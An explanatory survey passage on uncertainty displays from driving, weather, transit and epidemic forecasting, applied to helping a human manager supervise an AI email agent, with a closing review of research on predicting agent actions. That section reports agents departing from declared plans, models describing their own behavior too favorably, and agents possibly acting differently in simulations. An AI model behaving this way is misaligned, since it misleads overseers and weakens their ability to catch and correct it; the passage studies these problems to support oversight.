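All the differences were significant. The last row comes from runs with the same traffic on an open road, where the fog did not affect the sensors. The vague warning brought about half the improvement that perfect sensors would have. Drivers also found it more useful than the late warning and reported a lower workload with it. In a separate rain scenario, where they could see the road clearly, they rated its usefulness as roughly neutral.

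This is good evidence for warning early, even without knowing exactly what is wrong. But Krüger and colleagues based their safety comparison only on encounters that required action, so the figures don't show how often drivers braked or swerved unnecessarily. A slow vehicle in the other lane, for example, would have set off the same vague signal, even though a driver could have just passed it. For a supervisor who sees mostly harmless actions, unnecessary reactions could outnumber useful ones.

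The drivers also steered throughout, so the experiment did not test takeovers, and the belt predicted the approach of other vehicles rather than the car's own actions. Driessen (2019) reports some of the participants' comments in a master's thesis on the same experiment, also titled *Feeling Uncertain*. Two objected that they would never drive so fast in such fog. Another wanted a belt like this but would "probably be tempted to drive faster", which would offset some of the added safety. The rover drivers may likewise have used their predictor displays to drive faster.

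### Waiting for the alarm

A takeover request can improve a driver's reaction but make the driver less likely to anticipate trouble. *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, by He, Kanaan and Donmez, tested this with 24 novice and 24 experienced drivers. The simulated car stayed in its lane and kept its distance from the vehicle in front, while the drivers could earn a bonus by picking out phrases on a touchscreen.

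One group had a basic display that showed only whether the automation was on. A second group also received takeover requests and information about what the automation could currently handle. The third group received all of this plus information about the surrounding traffic. Every driver met eight situations with clues to what was about to happen. For example, an attentive driver who sees a vehicle merge ahead can predict that the vehicle behind it will probably have to brake. In four of the situations, the driver had to act to avoid a collision, and in the other four the automation could manage alone.

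Drivers with takeover requests acted or prepared ahead of time less often than drivers with the basic display, and paid less attention to clues on the road. Adding traffic information reversed this, and those drivers anticipated the most. They also kept the safest gaps in situations that required action, followed by drivers with requests but no traffic information, and then drivers with the basic display.

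So the requests made drivers safer even though the drivers anticipated less. This benefit depends on the request arriving, since people who rely on an alarm are unlikely to catch the first danger it misses. Likewise, an office manager who is asked to approve every email that an agent flags as risky could stop reading the others and miss a risky one that the agent classified as routine.

The traffic information helped drivers make their own projection, rather than giving them a forecast of what the automated car would do. They could then compare that projection with what they knew about the automation's limits. For an email agent, the nearest equivalent might be to tell the manager in one line that the recipient is outside the company and that the attachment covers forty customers, and leave the manager to work out the implications.

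### Feeling informed and intervening well

Trust is a particularly poor guide to whether a display helps when people supervise the car rather than just ride in it. The uncertainty symbol in Beller, Heesen and Vollrath's experiment raised trust. Colley and colleagues (2022) report that Helldin and others' confidence bars lowered it. Drivers handled takeovers better with either display. Krüger and colleagues count both experiments as evidence that drivers' trust came to match the system's abilities more closely, which can mean more trust or less, depending on how much drivers trusted the system at first.

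The car in Du and colleagues' study never did anything wrong, so a passenger who trusted it blindly would have had a safe ride. The same passenger would do badly in a car that sometimes fails, however well informed they felt. A company has the same problem if it tests an agent's display only on tasks the agent performs correctly. It would learn which display managers like, but not whether any manager would catch a leak.

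Faster takeovers are not a sufficient measure either, because a driver who grabs the wheel at every slight uncertainty will also be fast. A thesis by Wolfgang Spiessl addresses this by adapting a standard driving test. In the Automated Lane Change Test, the simulated car drives itself and sometimes makes an error that the driver has to notice. The test records average response time, missed errors and false interventions. A researcher could test the office manager similarly, by planting a few wrong attachments among a day's correct replies.

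## Drawing several possible futures: storm tracks, bus arrivals and epidemics

The vibrating belt gave drivers a forecast of two possible positions of another vehicle. A screen can show many more possibilities, and researchers in weather, transport and public health have compared ways of drawing them. Their forecasts often come from running one model many times, or from several models that give different results. Someone with twenty rollouts of the email agent has much the same problem of showing them on one screen in a way that helps the office manager act well.

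### Judging the spread without help

A supervisor without a range display has to imagine how much the outcome could vary. *Overconfidence in Projecting Uncertain Spatial Trajectories* (Herdener, Wickens and colleagues, 2016) tested how well people do this. Participants saw where a path started and where it had reached after a while, then predicted its later position. They saw several paths from the same model, each with random changes in heading and speed, so they could learn how much the paths varied.

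Participants predicted straight paths well on average but greatly underestimated how widely the end points would scatter. Asking them for frequencies instead of probabilities did not help. They predicted curved paths poorly and were again overconfident, although less so when the prediction was harder. People who were better at predicting the average were no better at predicting the spread. The office manager may likewise be good at guessing what the agent usually does but have little idea how often it does something else.

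A display can help people predict a path while it is on the screen. In *Effect of Visualization on Spatial Trajectory Prediction under Uncertainty*, Pugh, Wickens and colleagues (2017) found that participants who saw a shaded cone showing where the path might go predicted its average position more accurately than those who didn't. Once the cone was removed, they did worse than people who had never had it, and they kept no advantage in judging the spread. Pugh, Wickens and colleagues (2018) reported the same pattern for straight and curved paths in *Effect of Visualization Training on Uncertain Spatial Trajectory Predictions*. A company that gives its supervisors a range display should therefore not expect them to learn the agent's habits from it, and they may be worse off than before if it stops working.

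### Five ways to draw a range

The experiments in this field mostly use five forms:

- A shaded cone starts at the present position and widens with time. Its outline encloses the future position with some fixed probability, such as two thirds.
- A bundle of sampled paths shows individual runs of the model as separate lines. The path is more likely to go where the lines are denser.
- Animated samples, also called hypothetical outcome plots, show such runs one after another instead of all at once.
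- A quantile dotplot shows equally likely outcomes as dots stacked along an axis.
- A stated probability gives one number for one event, such as a 30 percent chance of frost.

The dotplot is the least familiar of these, but it is easy to read with an example. Suppose a transit app works out twenty equally likely arrival times for a bus, in minutes from now: 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 11, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15 and 17. Drawn as dots, they look like this:

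```
             o
          o  o  o
       o  o  o  o  o
 o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o  o     o
 6  7  8  9 10 11 12 13 14 15 16 17
```

Each dot stands for a 5 percent chance. A rider who reaches the stop at minute 9 misses the bus if it comes at minute 6, 7 or 8. Those columns hold four dots, so the chance of missing it is 20 percent. An ordinary app would show only the most likely time, 10 minutes. A rider who trusted that and arrived at minute 10 would have a 35 percent chance of missing the bus.

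The rider can also use the dots to compare arriving at minute 8 with arriving at minute 9. The later arrival saves a minute of waiting in eighteen cases out of twenty, but in the other two the rider misses a bus they would have caught. Arriving later is therefore worth it only if missing the bus is less bad than nine extra minutes of waiting. Someone going to a job interview and someone meeting friends can use the same dots and make different choices.

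### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center publishes a "cone of uncertainty" for each storm. Its width is based on five years of past forecasts, and the center of the storm has about a 66 percent chance of staying inside. The cone widens because the forecast is less certain further ahead. It doesn't show the size of the storm.

Many people still read the cone's width as the storm's size. In a 2016 experiment by Ruginski and others, participants estimated the damage at a given location from one of five displays: three versions of the cone, a single average track, or a bundle of sampled tracks. Participants who saw any of the cones expected more damage on the center line at a later time than at an earlier one, while those who saw the bundle expected less damage at the later time.

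Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, tested the misreading directly. They showed students the starting size or wind speed of a storm and an oil rig somewhere on the map. The students had to assume that the storm would hit the rig and choose its size or wind speed on arrival from a nine-step scale. Neither display gave any reason to expect a change. At the center of the forecast, students who saw the cone nevertheless raised their size estimates by 0.69 of a step more than students who saw sampled tracks, and their wind estimates by 0.85 of a step more. Afterwards, the researchers asked what the display had shown:

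| | Cone | Sampled tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Said the display showed the hurricane growing | 70% | 39% |
| Said it showed forecasters becoming less certain over time | 39% | 53% |

Sampled tracks were clearly better, but almost half of the students who saw them still missed the main point of the display. The students had received only a brief explanation, and Padilla and colleagues acknowledge that more instruction might have prevented some errors.

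The tracks also caused a separate mistake about wind strength. Students judged the wind to be weaker at rigs further from the center, where the lines are further apart, and this effect was stronger with the tracks than with the cone. Padilla and colleagues see this as a sign that viewers understood how the probability was distributed. But the students were supposed to assume a hit, so they seem to have mistaken a less likely storm for a weaker one. An office manager could make the same mistake by treating an unlikely leak as a minor one.

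### The pull of a single path

A sampled track is only one example of where the storm might go. A town under a line is in no more danger than a town just beside it. The risk is higher where the lines are denser. To test whether people understand this, Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students two oil rigs about 100 kilometers apart and asked which would suffer more damage. The correct answer was always the rig closer to the center of the forecast.

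Students wrongly chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials (44 percent) when it lay on a track, but in only 12 of 688 when the closer rig did. A third experiment let 35 other students answer that the damage would be equal. Those who still picked a rig chose the farther one in 238 of 420 trials when it lay on a track, but in only 1 of 481 when it did not.

Padilla and colleagues concluded that bundles suit judgments about areas or overall patterns better than judgments about single points. This is awkward for supervision, because a supervisor usually cares about particular points. If one of twenty rollouts involves the company's largest client, the manager may give it far more weight than a 5 percent chance warrants. That may be acceptable when the possible harm is serious, but when it is trivial, the manager intervenes needlessly.

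*Graphical uncertainty representations for ensemble predictions* reports an experiment in which people substantially overestimated probabilities when they used summary plots and showed the smallest overall bias when they used the bundle. People who were less comfortable with numbers made larger errors.

Padilla and colleagues suggest that animation might reduce the influence of any single line, since each line would soon fade from the screen, but they warn that animated graphics often do little to help learners. An experiment outside weather forecasting, by Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), gives some support for animated samples. They worked better than error bars or violin plots, which draw a distribution's density, when people judged how reliably one quantity would exceed another.

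### Betting on a bus

Most of these experiments tested what people believed after looking at a display, but research on bus arrivals went on to test what they did. *When(ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) introduced the quantile dotplot for small screens. People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less with dots than with a smooth density curve. This gain is modest and doesn't prove that dotplots would help people catch more buses.

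In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) had 408 people decide when to leave for a bus. Each person made as many as 40 decisions using one of ten displays in a mock-up of a real transit app. In one scenario, they earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the bus stop. Participants received their coins as a cash bonus. After each decision, they learned when the bus had come.

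Fernandes and colleagues scored each choice by its average payoff over all possible arrival times, divided by the average payoff of the best possible choice. They did not use the actual outcome because a good decision can turn out badly. By the last trial, people shown 50 dots scored 97 percent, which was 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time (uncertainty range 2 to 8 points).

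The five-point gain is small, because people without any uncertainty information already scored about 92 percent. The gain in consistency may matter more. A typical person's scores varied from decision to decision by about 3 points (one standard deviation) with 50 dots and by about 7 with the single time. For the final trial, the study's statistical model predicts that more than 95 percent of decisions with 50 dots would score above 80 percent, while a fair number with the single time could fall below 70 percent. One bad decision can outweigh many good ones in supervision, so a display that prevents the worst decisions is more valuable than its effect on the average score suggests.

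Twenty dots did nearly as well as fifty. A curve showing, for each minute, the chance that the bus had not yet come also did nearly as well, although earlier researchers had thought the public would find such curves confusing. Density curves and interval bars, which designers often consider simpler, did worse.

The results for text were uneven. Some participants saw a sentence giving the time after which the bus had a 60, 85 or 99 percent chance of arriving. The 60 and 99 percent versions worked nearly as well as the 20 dots, but the 85 percent version was little better than no uncertainty information. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that people read 85 percent as almost certain. They also point out that a sentence gives only one point of the distribution, which may not be the one a particular decision needs, so they don't expect 60 or 99 percent to work well in every situation.

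People needed practice, though. With the best displays, scores rose by about 5 points over the 40 trials. Each trial took seconds and ended by showing when the bus arrived. The office manager would learn much more slowly and would get no such feedback on the emails they stopped.

### One number for one event

Stating a probability can work well when the designer knows which event matters. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) had people decide whether to salt roads before a cold night. Participants paid for salt from a virtual budget and lost money if an unsalted road froze, according to *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, which adapts the task. Those who saw the chance of freezing made more accurate decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a predicted low temperature.

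If salting a road costs *C* and an icy road costs *L*, salting pays off when the probability of freezing is greater than *C*/*L*. With costs of 1,000 and 5,000 dollars, for example, the threshold is 20 percent. A road manager can't tell from a predicted low of 34°F, which is above freezing, whether the chance of ice is 10 percent or 40.

*Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) tested people on several hypothetical decisions about weather and climate. They consistently did better with uncertainty estimates, although some ways of expressing them worked better in some situations than in others. The bus experiment gives a plausible reason for this variation. "A 30 percent chance of ice" is about exactly the event the road manager fears, whereas a sentence about minute 8 helps only a rider deciding about minute 8.

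A stated probability can also sum up the risk along a whole path. In a thesis on private flying, *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, Parmar (2020) supplemented a cockpit weather radar with the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather at least once in the next 45 minutes. With the radar alone, pilots have to project the storm's movement themselves from an image that can be up to 14 minutes old. Participants made better decisions with the probability than without it, and their decisions improved further as its accuracy increased.

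People might find it hard to work out the combined risk of several actions. If each of an agent's next ten emails has an independent 2 percent chance of leaking something, a manager who reviews them one at a time sees only a 2 percent risk each time, but the probability of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent.

Tielrooij (2022), in *Arrival Management Support in the Presence of Prediction Uncertainty*, drew the uncertainty in aircraft arrival times on the time line that air traffic staff use to plan landings, but three experiments showed no advantage. Participants had trouble understanding the uncertainty on the display. Tielrooij thinks the task itself had also become more complex, because participants had to consider how the traffic could develop and how likely each possibility was, instead of just how it would develop.

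The bus rider had one uncertain time and one choice to make, while the arrival planner had to fit many flights with uncertain arrival times onto the same runway. A supervisor watching one agent is closer to the rider, but if a dozen agents share a mailbox and a budget, the supervisor's task is closer to the planner's, and a separate range for each agent might not help much.

### How many futures to show

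At a 2013 meeting that LeClerc describes, Major General Michael Walsh of the US Army Corps of Engineers told atmospheric scientists that 61 models of a storm track did not help people like him. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said. Researchers have since studied how many forecasts people can use.

In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) showed Americans line charts of predicted COVID-19 deaths. In the first experiment, 200 people saw charts with one to fifteen forecasts, each from a different research group, and a chart with a shaded 95 percent interval. For each chart, they rated their trust from 0 to 100 and said whether deaths would rise, fall or stay the same over the next two weeks.

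Trust was lowest with two forecasts, rose as the researchers added more, and leveled off somewhere between six and nine. But people trusted the simplest charts most. On average, they rated the shaded interval about 10 points above the single forecast, about 20 points above nine forecasts and 36 points above two. Two forecasts may have scored lowest because people saw the differing lines as just a disagreement between experts.

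The interval and the single forecast were also among the charts least likely to lead people to the right prediction. Deaths fell by 32 percent over the two weeks, and the chart with five forecasts was among those that most often led people to predict a fall. People's trust in a chart therefore did not match how accurately they predicted with it, much as pilots' preferences among traffic displays had not matched their timing.

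The accuracy result is weaker than the trust result because everyone in the experiment was predicting the same two weeks. A chart could score well simply because its lines happened to slope downwards, without improving anyone's judgment. In the second experiment, with 299 people, adding a worst-case line to the ordinary forecasts made people less likely to predict the fall in deaths. If deaths had risen, the same line would probably have made their predictions look better.

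The point at which trust levels off also varies. In the second experiment, it came after seven forecasts when the chart included a best-case line and after five when it included a worst-case line. When the chart included neither, there was no clear plateau. Those lines were closer together, and people often could not count them. When asked how many there were, they came within one line only 57 percent of the time, compared with around 90 percent in the first experiment.

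A third experiment suggests that people pay more attention to how an interval looks than to its label. The researchers showed 800 people the same shaded band with different labels, from 25 to 99 percent. A 25 percent interval should miss the truth three times out of four, but people still trusted it highly. A designer who draws a band around an agent's predicted spending can't rely on a small caption to show the manager how often the actual spending may fall outside it.

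### Stopping the power before the wind rises

The experiment most similar to supervision comes from *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making with Multiple Forecast Visualizations* (Matzen, Stites and colleagues, 2024). In it, 192 people played the operator of an electric circuit in an area with high fire danger. If the wind rose above 50 miles per hour within the hour, a fallen power line could start a fire. Participants saw one wind forecast and could add up to nineteen more, one click at a time, before deciding whether to turn the circuit off.

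Participants had to decide whether to shut off a power circuit, and both kinds of error cost them money. When forecasts were free, a shutdown cost 2 cents, leaving the power on in a dangerous wind cost 10, and a correct decision earned 5. If *p* is the probability of dangerous wind, turning the circuit off earns an average of 5*p* − 2 cents and leaving it on earns 5(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, so turning it off is better when *p* is above 35 percent. Participants didn't know this threshold, but they shut the circuit down far more often when half of the forecasts showed dangerous wind than when a quarter did.

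When forecasts were free, people looked at about five or six before deciding. They looked at more when a quarter or half of the forecasts crossed the danger line, and at fewer when nearly all or none did. It made no difference whether the first forecast was the highest, the lowest or an average one.

That changed when each extra forecast cost one cent. People bought very few and often based their decision on the first. Compared with people who had free forecasts, they shut down the circuit more often when the risk was 5 or 25 percent, and less often when it was 50 or 75 percent. They intervened needlessly more often and missed more dangers. Those who saw the lowest forecast first shut down less often than those who saw the highest first, although they could have seen the other extreme for one cent.

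Some people hardly ever bought a forecast. In the group that saw the lowest forecast first, these people left the circuit on in 69 percent of the trials with dangerous wind, compared with 34 percent for the rest of the group. Their average bonus was minus 15 cents, while the others earned 81 cents. Only 19 of the 144 people who saw a fixed order correctly described the pattern.

Matzen and colleagues warn that online workers are unusually reluctant to give up any of their bonus, and that such a small cost would hardly deter real grid operators. But a busy office manager has to spend time rather than money, and twenty rollouts of an email agent take longer to read than twenty lines on a chart. A manager who reads only the first rollout is in effect using a single-path forecast, and whoever chose the order of the rollouts has influenced the decision.

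### Futures that cannot be averaged

The experiments so far concern forecasts of a place on a map, a moment in time or a quantity such as wind speed. These outcomes vary continuously, so a storm that might pass east or west of a town might also pass over it. But an agent's possible next actions are usually separate options with nothing in between, such as sending the spreadsheet or asking the customer which invoice they mean.

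In *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2026) studied how 1,000 people made predictions from charts with competing forecasts. Many tried to average the forecasts by eye. Others picked one forecast and ignored the rest, which the researchers count as a departure from rational judgment. Some relied on incidental features of the chart, such as the point where two lines crossed.

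An agent's actions can't be averaged, so it may be even more tempting to pick only the most likely one. If the agent sends the spreadsheet in 13 of 20 rollouts, a manager could reasonably call that the most likely action. But ignoring the other seven would be a mistake, because in two of them the agent forwards the whole folder to an outside accountant.

Not all five forms still work after the change. A cone doesn't, because there is no space between the actions to shade. Animation can still play rollouts one after another, and a stated probability works as before. Dots also work if the designer groups them by action, but the columns no longer have a natural order. The manager therefore can't draw a line and count every dot to its left, as the bus rider could at minute 9.

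Sometimes the designer can get an axis back by showing effects instead of actions. Suppose the folder contains the bank details of 200 other companies:

| Rollouts | What the agent does | Other companies exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Sends the spreadsheet | 39 |
| 5 | Asks which invoice the customer means | 0 |
| 2 | Forwards the whole folder | 200 |

The number of exposed companies can be plotted on an axis, like minutes or miles. The average is about 45, but no rollout produced that number, and a shaded band around it would wrongly suggest that 20 or 100 exposed companies were realistic possibilities. Twenty dots would show three separate clusters. In their storm study, Padilla and colleagues likewise list the ability to show clusters and outliers among the advantages of sampled paths over summaries.

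To group the rollouts by action, someone has to decide which ones count as the same action, a decision that dots on a time axis don't require. Suppose the agent words its email in five different ways across the 13 rollouts that send the spreadsheet, and uses no version more than three or four times. If the program treats each version as a separate action, asking the customer, with five rollouts, could look like the agent's most likely next step. The program should therefore group rollouts by what they do to the customer's data rather than by their wording.

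The designer also has to choose which group comes first. Sorting by likelihood puts the spreadsheet at the top and the folder at the bottom, where a hurried manager may never see it. Sorting by severity puts the folder first, and a manager who reads no further may stop the agent over a future that occurs in one rollout out of ten. Matzen and colleagues' participants made both kinds of error when they decided on the first forecast alone, but not when they could freely look further. A list that fits on one screen, with a count beside each action, would come closest to that condition.

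## Predicting what a trained agent will do next

The twenty rollouts of the email agent are possible only if the company can copy the agent and simulate its mailbox. A designer could also ask the agent what it will do, inspect its internals, or sample only its next action.

| Source of the forecast | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent for its plan | An agent that can describe its next steps | The agent departs from the plan or describes itself too favorably |
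| Read the agent's internal state | Access to the computations inside the agent, and a way to interpret them | The agent may hold no plan that anyone can read |
| Run a copy in a simulator | A copy of the agent and a model of its surroundings | The simulator is wrong, or the agent behaves differently in it |
| Sample the next action many times | A copy of the agent and everything it has seen so far | Rare actions don't appear, and the forecast covers only one step |

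A rollout combines sampling with simulation.

### Asking the agent

The easiest way to predict what an agent will do next is to ask it, because any language-model agent can write a list of steps. But the agent may not follow the list. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined 21,120 runs by coding agents under eight variations of a plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and improved results, so the agents had evidently been drifting away from it. However, these agents were given their plans, and they might keep more closely to plans they wrote themselves.

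*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) concerns plans that agents make themselves, and uses the term "Plan Declaration–Execution Gap" for any mismatch between those plans and what the agents do. In one design it describes, a planner writes the plan and hands it to a separate executor, but nothing forces the executor to follow it. The software could enforce the plan by blocking every other step. The preview would then be reliable only because the agent was restricted to it, and the email agent could no longer adapt if the invoice turned out to be in another folder.

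The office manager could also ask the agent a more general question, such as how often it attaches the wrong file. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared such self-predictions with measured behavior on nine evaluations, which covered behaviors such as giving in to pushback, breaking rules while using tools and lying under pressure. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences between situations perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean they didn't track them at all.

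| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about itself, given its own past record | 0.19 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
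| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

The models seem able to predict to some extent how AI systems behave, but very little about how they differ from one another. Their answers were also more flattering when the question was about "you". For harmful behaviors, models estimated their own rate at 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. This test is harder than predicting a single step, because in the evaluations with long tasks the models saw only the starting situation. Partway through a task, there is much more information to base a prediction on, such as what the agent has already found.

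But a model predicting its own choice still has to forecast that choice before doing the reasoning that leads to it. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) includes a test of this, in which a model predicts how it will resolve a moral dilemma after reasoning through it step by step.

Developers can train an agent to forecast its own actions. In *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to write out their next few actions as well as take them. They aimed to improve the agents' performance rather than displays for supervisors, and the success rate on simulated science tasks rose from 64.5 to 72.5 percent. Agents did best when they practiced forecasting two actions beyond the current one, and slightly worse with four, since later actions depend more on results the agent hasn't seen yet.

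These forecasts would mislead a supervisor, because the training used only successful runs. Suppose the email agent succeeds only when it asks which invoice the customer means. A forecaster trained on those runs would learn that the agent always asks, although it does so in just 5 of 20 rollouts. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) instead requires forecasts to describe failed runs honestly, including wasted loops and missing preconditions. The agent receives these forecasts so that it can reconsider, but a supervisor needs the same kind.

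Training a model to predict its own behavior can also change that behavior. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior and found that the models' predictions could improve, but that they partly described the models as they had been before the training.

Researchers can also predict a model's decisions from its other answers, without relying on its description of itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that infers a belief from the probabilities a model states, then uses that belief to predict decisions the researchers had held back. More capable models acted more consistently on the inferred belief, so models may become easier to predict in this respect as they grow more capable.

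### Reading a plan or running the agent forward

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared internal states with simulation on agents much simpler than today's language models. The agents had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. A player can push a box but not pull it, so one bad move can make the puzzle unsolvable. There were three types of agent:

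- Explicit planners try out moves in an internal model of the game before they choose. One of them, MuZero, uses a search procedure that people designed, and another, Thinker, learns how to plan.
- An implicit planner, DRC, has no separate model or search procedure, but behaves as if it plans. For example, it plays better when it has more time to compute.
- A non-planning agent, IMPALA, does neither.

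For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the next five moves. A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. The network also predicted whether the agent would step on a marked tile, which had no effect on the game, within five moves.

The network correctly predicted all five of MuZero's next moves 40 percent of the time when given only the current position and move. This rose to 87 percent when it also received the line of play that MuZero had explored most. If errors on successive moves were independent, accuracy per move would have risen from about 83 to 97 percent.

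DRC and IMPALA have no readable plan, only the activity of their artificial neurons. Using that activity moderately improved predictions of their moves, but not predictions about the marked tile. Chung and colleagues think the agents may have ignored the tile because it gave them no reward. An email agent that learned only to close tickets might similarly keep no internal record of whose bank details a file contains.

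Simulation at first gave even better predictions. Chung and colleagues ran DRC and IMPALA five moves ahead in a learned model of the game, and the resulting predictions were more accurate than those from the explicit planners' plans. The learned model was almost identical to the real game, so the agents behaved almost the same way in both.

They then made the model worse in three ways. They shrank it, made the agent's moves fail at random a quarter of the time, or displayed the player's character up to one step from its true position. The small model let a box pass through a wall, and in the other two versions the character faded or disappeared. Predictions of moves generally suffered less when they came from plans than from simulation. A plan can still show the agent's goal even if it is wrong about what will happen, while a simulated agent ends up in positions that never came up in training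 and may act strangely there. For the marked tile, neither method was consistently better, because both had to predict the effects of the moves correctly. That matters because the office manager often needs to know an action's effect to see that it is harmful.

The plans and simulations in this comparison came from different agents, which may account for part of the result. The agents also always played their most likely move, so one rollout was enough to represent the future. A language-model agent usually has no separate search procedure to read. The closest equivalent is its written reasoning, which can be false. A company that accesses its model through another company's API generally can't see the model's internal activity either.

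### Simulating screens and mailboxes

A simulator for a language-model agent has to produce what the agent would see next, such as a web page, a phone screen or another program's reply. Researchers call such a simulator a world model. *SeerGuard* (2026), which describes a safety framework for phone agents, divides world models into those that describe the next screen in words and those that draw it. WebWorld, which uses words, was trained on more than a million interactions with websites. According to *MobileDreamer* (2026), descriptions in words lose the positions of buttons and other elements, while drawing screens takes a lot of computation and often gets small details wrong. Most of these systems also predict only one step ahead.

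A more worrying fault of drawn screens is that they can miss large changes. Yu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents*, found that the predicted screen often stayed close to the current one even when the real screen changed a great deal, and that this happened more often with larger changes. A supervisor could therefore see a forecast of almost no change for the actions that change the most. Their own model avoids drawing the screen and cuts the time per prediction by up to 98.9 percent, but in use it produces only a score for each candidate action, so a supervisor has no predicted screen to look at.

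Even a simulator that draws screens perfectly would fail if the current screen lacked the information needed to predict the next one. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) describes 800 pairs of situations with the same phone screen and the same action but different outcomes. For example, the result of "paste" depends on what the user last copied. A simulator that sees only the screen must make the same prediction for both situations in a pair, so it gets at least one wrong. Giving the simulators the full history of earlier screens and actions helped only a little, but giving them the missing fact restored most of their accuracy.

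*Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, points out that agents that call other programs are constantly changing things they can't observe. In the email example, an address such as "accounts@" may forward messages to an outside bookkeeper. Neither the draft nor the agent's screen would show this, so the simulator would need the mail server's forwarding rules.

A company can avoid some of these errors by copying the real mailbox and server settings instead of learning a model of them, but it can't copy the customers. When the agent asks a customer which invoice they mean, the simulator has to make up the reply, and the rest of the rollout depends on it.

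The agent may also behave differently in an artificial setting. Blandfort and Pawar tried to predict models' behavior by observing them in newly generated scenarios similar to the real tests. The correlation averaged only 0.14, although it reached 0.56 for a set of tests of misaligned agents. An agent that recognizes that a mailbox is simulated might also be more careful with it than with a real one.

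Even an accurate forecast might add nothing. *Beyond Next-Screen Prediction* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well programs choose among up to three actions proposed by a phone agent. With the help of predicted screens, two general-purpose language models chose the reference action, meaning the one in the recorded example, slightly more often than the agent did by itself, by 1.7 and 2.5 percentage points. The researchers then trained one program on up to 26,365 examples to judge actions from the current screen alone, and trained another in the same way with predicted screens added. The two ranked actions almost equally well, differing by less than 0.001 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

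This is evidence that a predicted screen doesn't always help whoever makes the decision. But the task was to find the useful action rather than the harmful one, and the office manager hasn't practiced on thousands of labeled examples. The effect of an ordinary click is also usually clear from the button, unlike the effect of attaching a file that nobody has opened.

### Actions too rare to sample

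To find out an agent's very next action, a company can let the agent choose and then hold the action before it takes effect, as an approval request does. This works better than any forecast. Further samples show how consistently the agent makes the same choice and what it might do if the manager refused. Rollouts to later steps rely on sampling at every step, and the main weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare actions.

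If an action has probability *p*, the chance that it is absent from *n* independent samples is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

As noted earlier, 20 samples miss an action with a 1 percent chance about 82 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the designer needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1,

which means 299 samples.

| Chance of the action | Chance that 20 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
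|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

The number of rollouts needed is roughly 3 divided by the probability. If each rollout has ten steps, 299 rollouts require almost 3,000 calls to the model for a single email.

A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of the probability. If none of 20 rollouts contains a leak, the true chance could still be as high as about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If two of 20 contain one, it could be anywhere from about 1 to 32 percent.

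More samples would not necessarily improve the manager's interventions. In the earlier example, 20 of the agent's 1,000 actions were harmful. Suppose all 20 come from 40 risky moments, each with a 50 percent chance of harm. Drawing 20 samples at each moment would almost certainly reveal the danger. A manager who stepped in every time would stop all 20 harmful actions and about 20 harmless ones.

If each of the 1,000 moments has a 2 percent chance of harm, 20 samples would show a harmful action at about a third of them. The manager would stop about 7 of the 20 harmful actions and about 326 of the 980 harmless ones, which is no better than stopping at random. With 299 samples, nearly every moment would look dangerous. Sampling can find riskier moments, but if the risk is the same everywhere, the manager can tell when an accident is about to happen only by holding the action the agent has chosen.

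In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to estimate rare risks without running a huge number of tests. For each request in a test set, they estimate the probability *p* that the model responds with some harmful behavior, even if it didn't do so on the first try. They convert *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest score among *n* requests tends to rise linearly with log *n*, so they fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to a much larger number of requests.

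When 900 requests were used to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 percent could mean a true risk anywhere from 0.1 to 10 percent. The method also predicts risk for a whole deployment, so it could help a company decide whether to launch the email agent, but the manager couldn't use it to choose which email to check.

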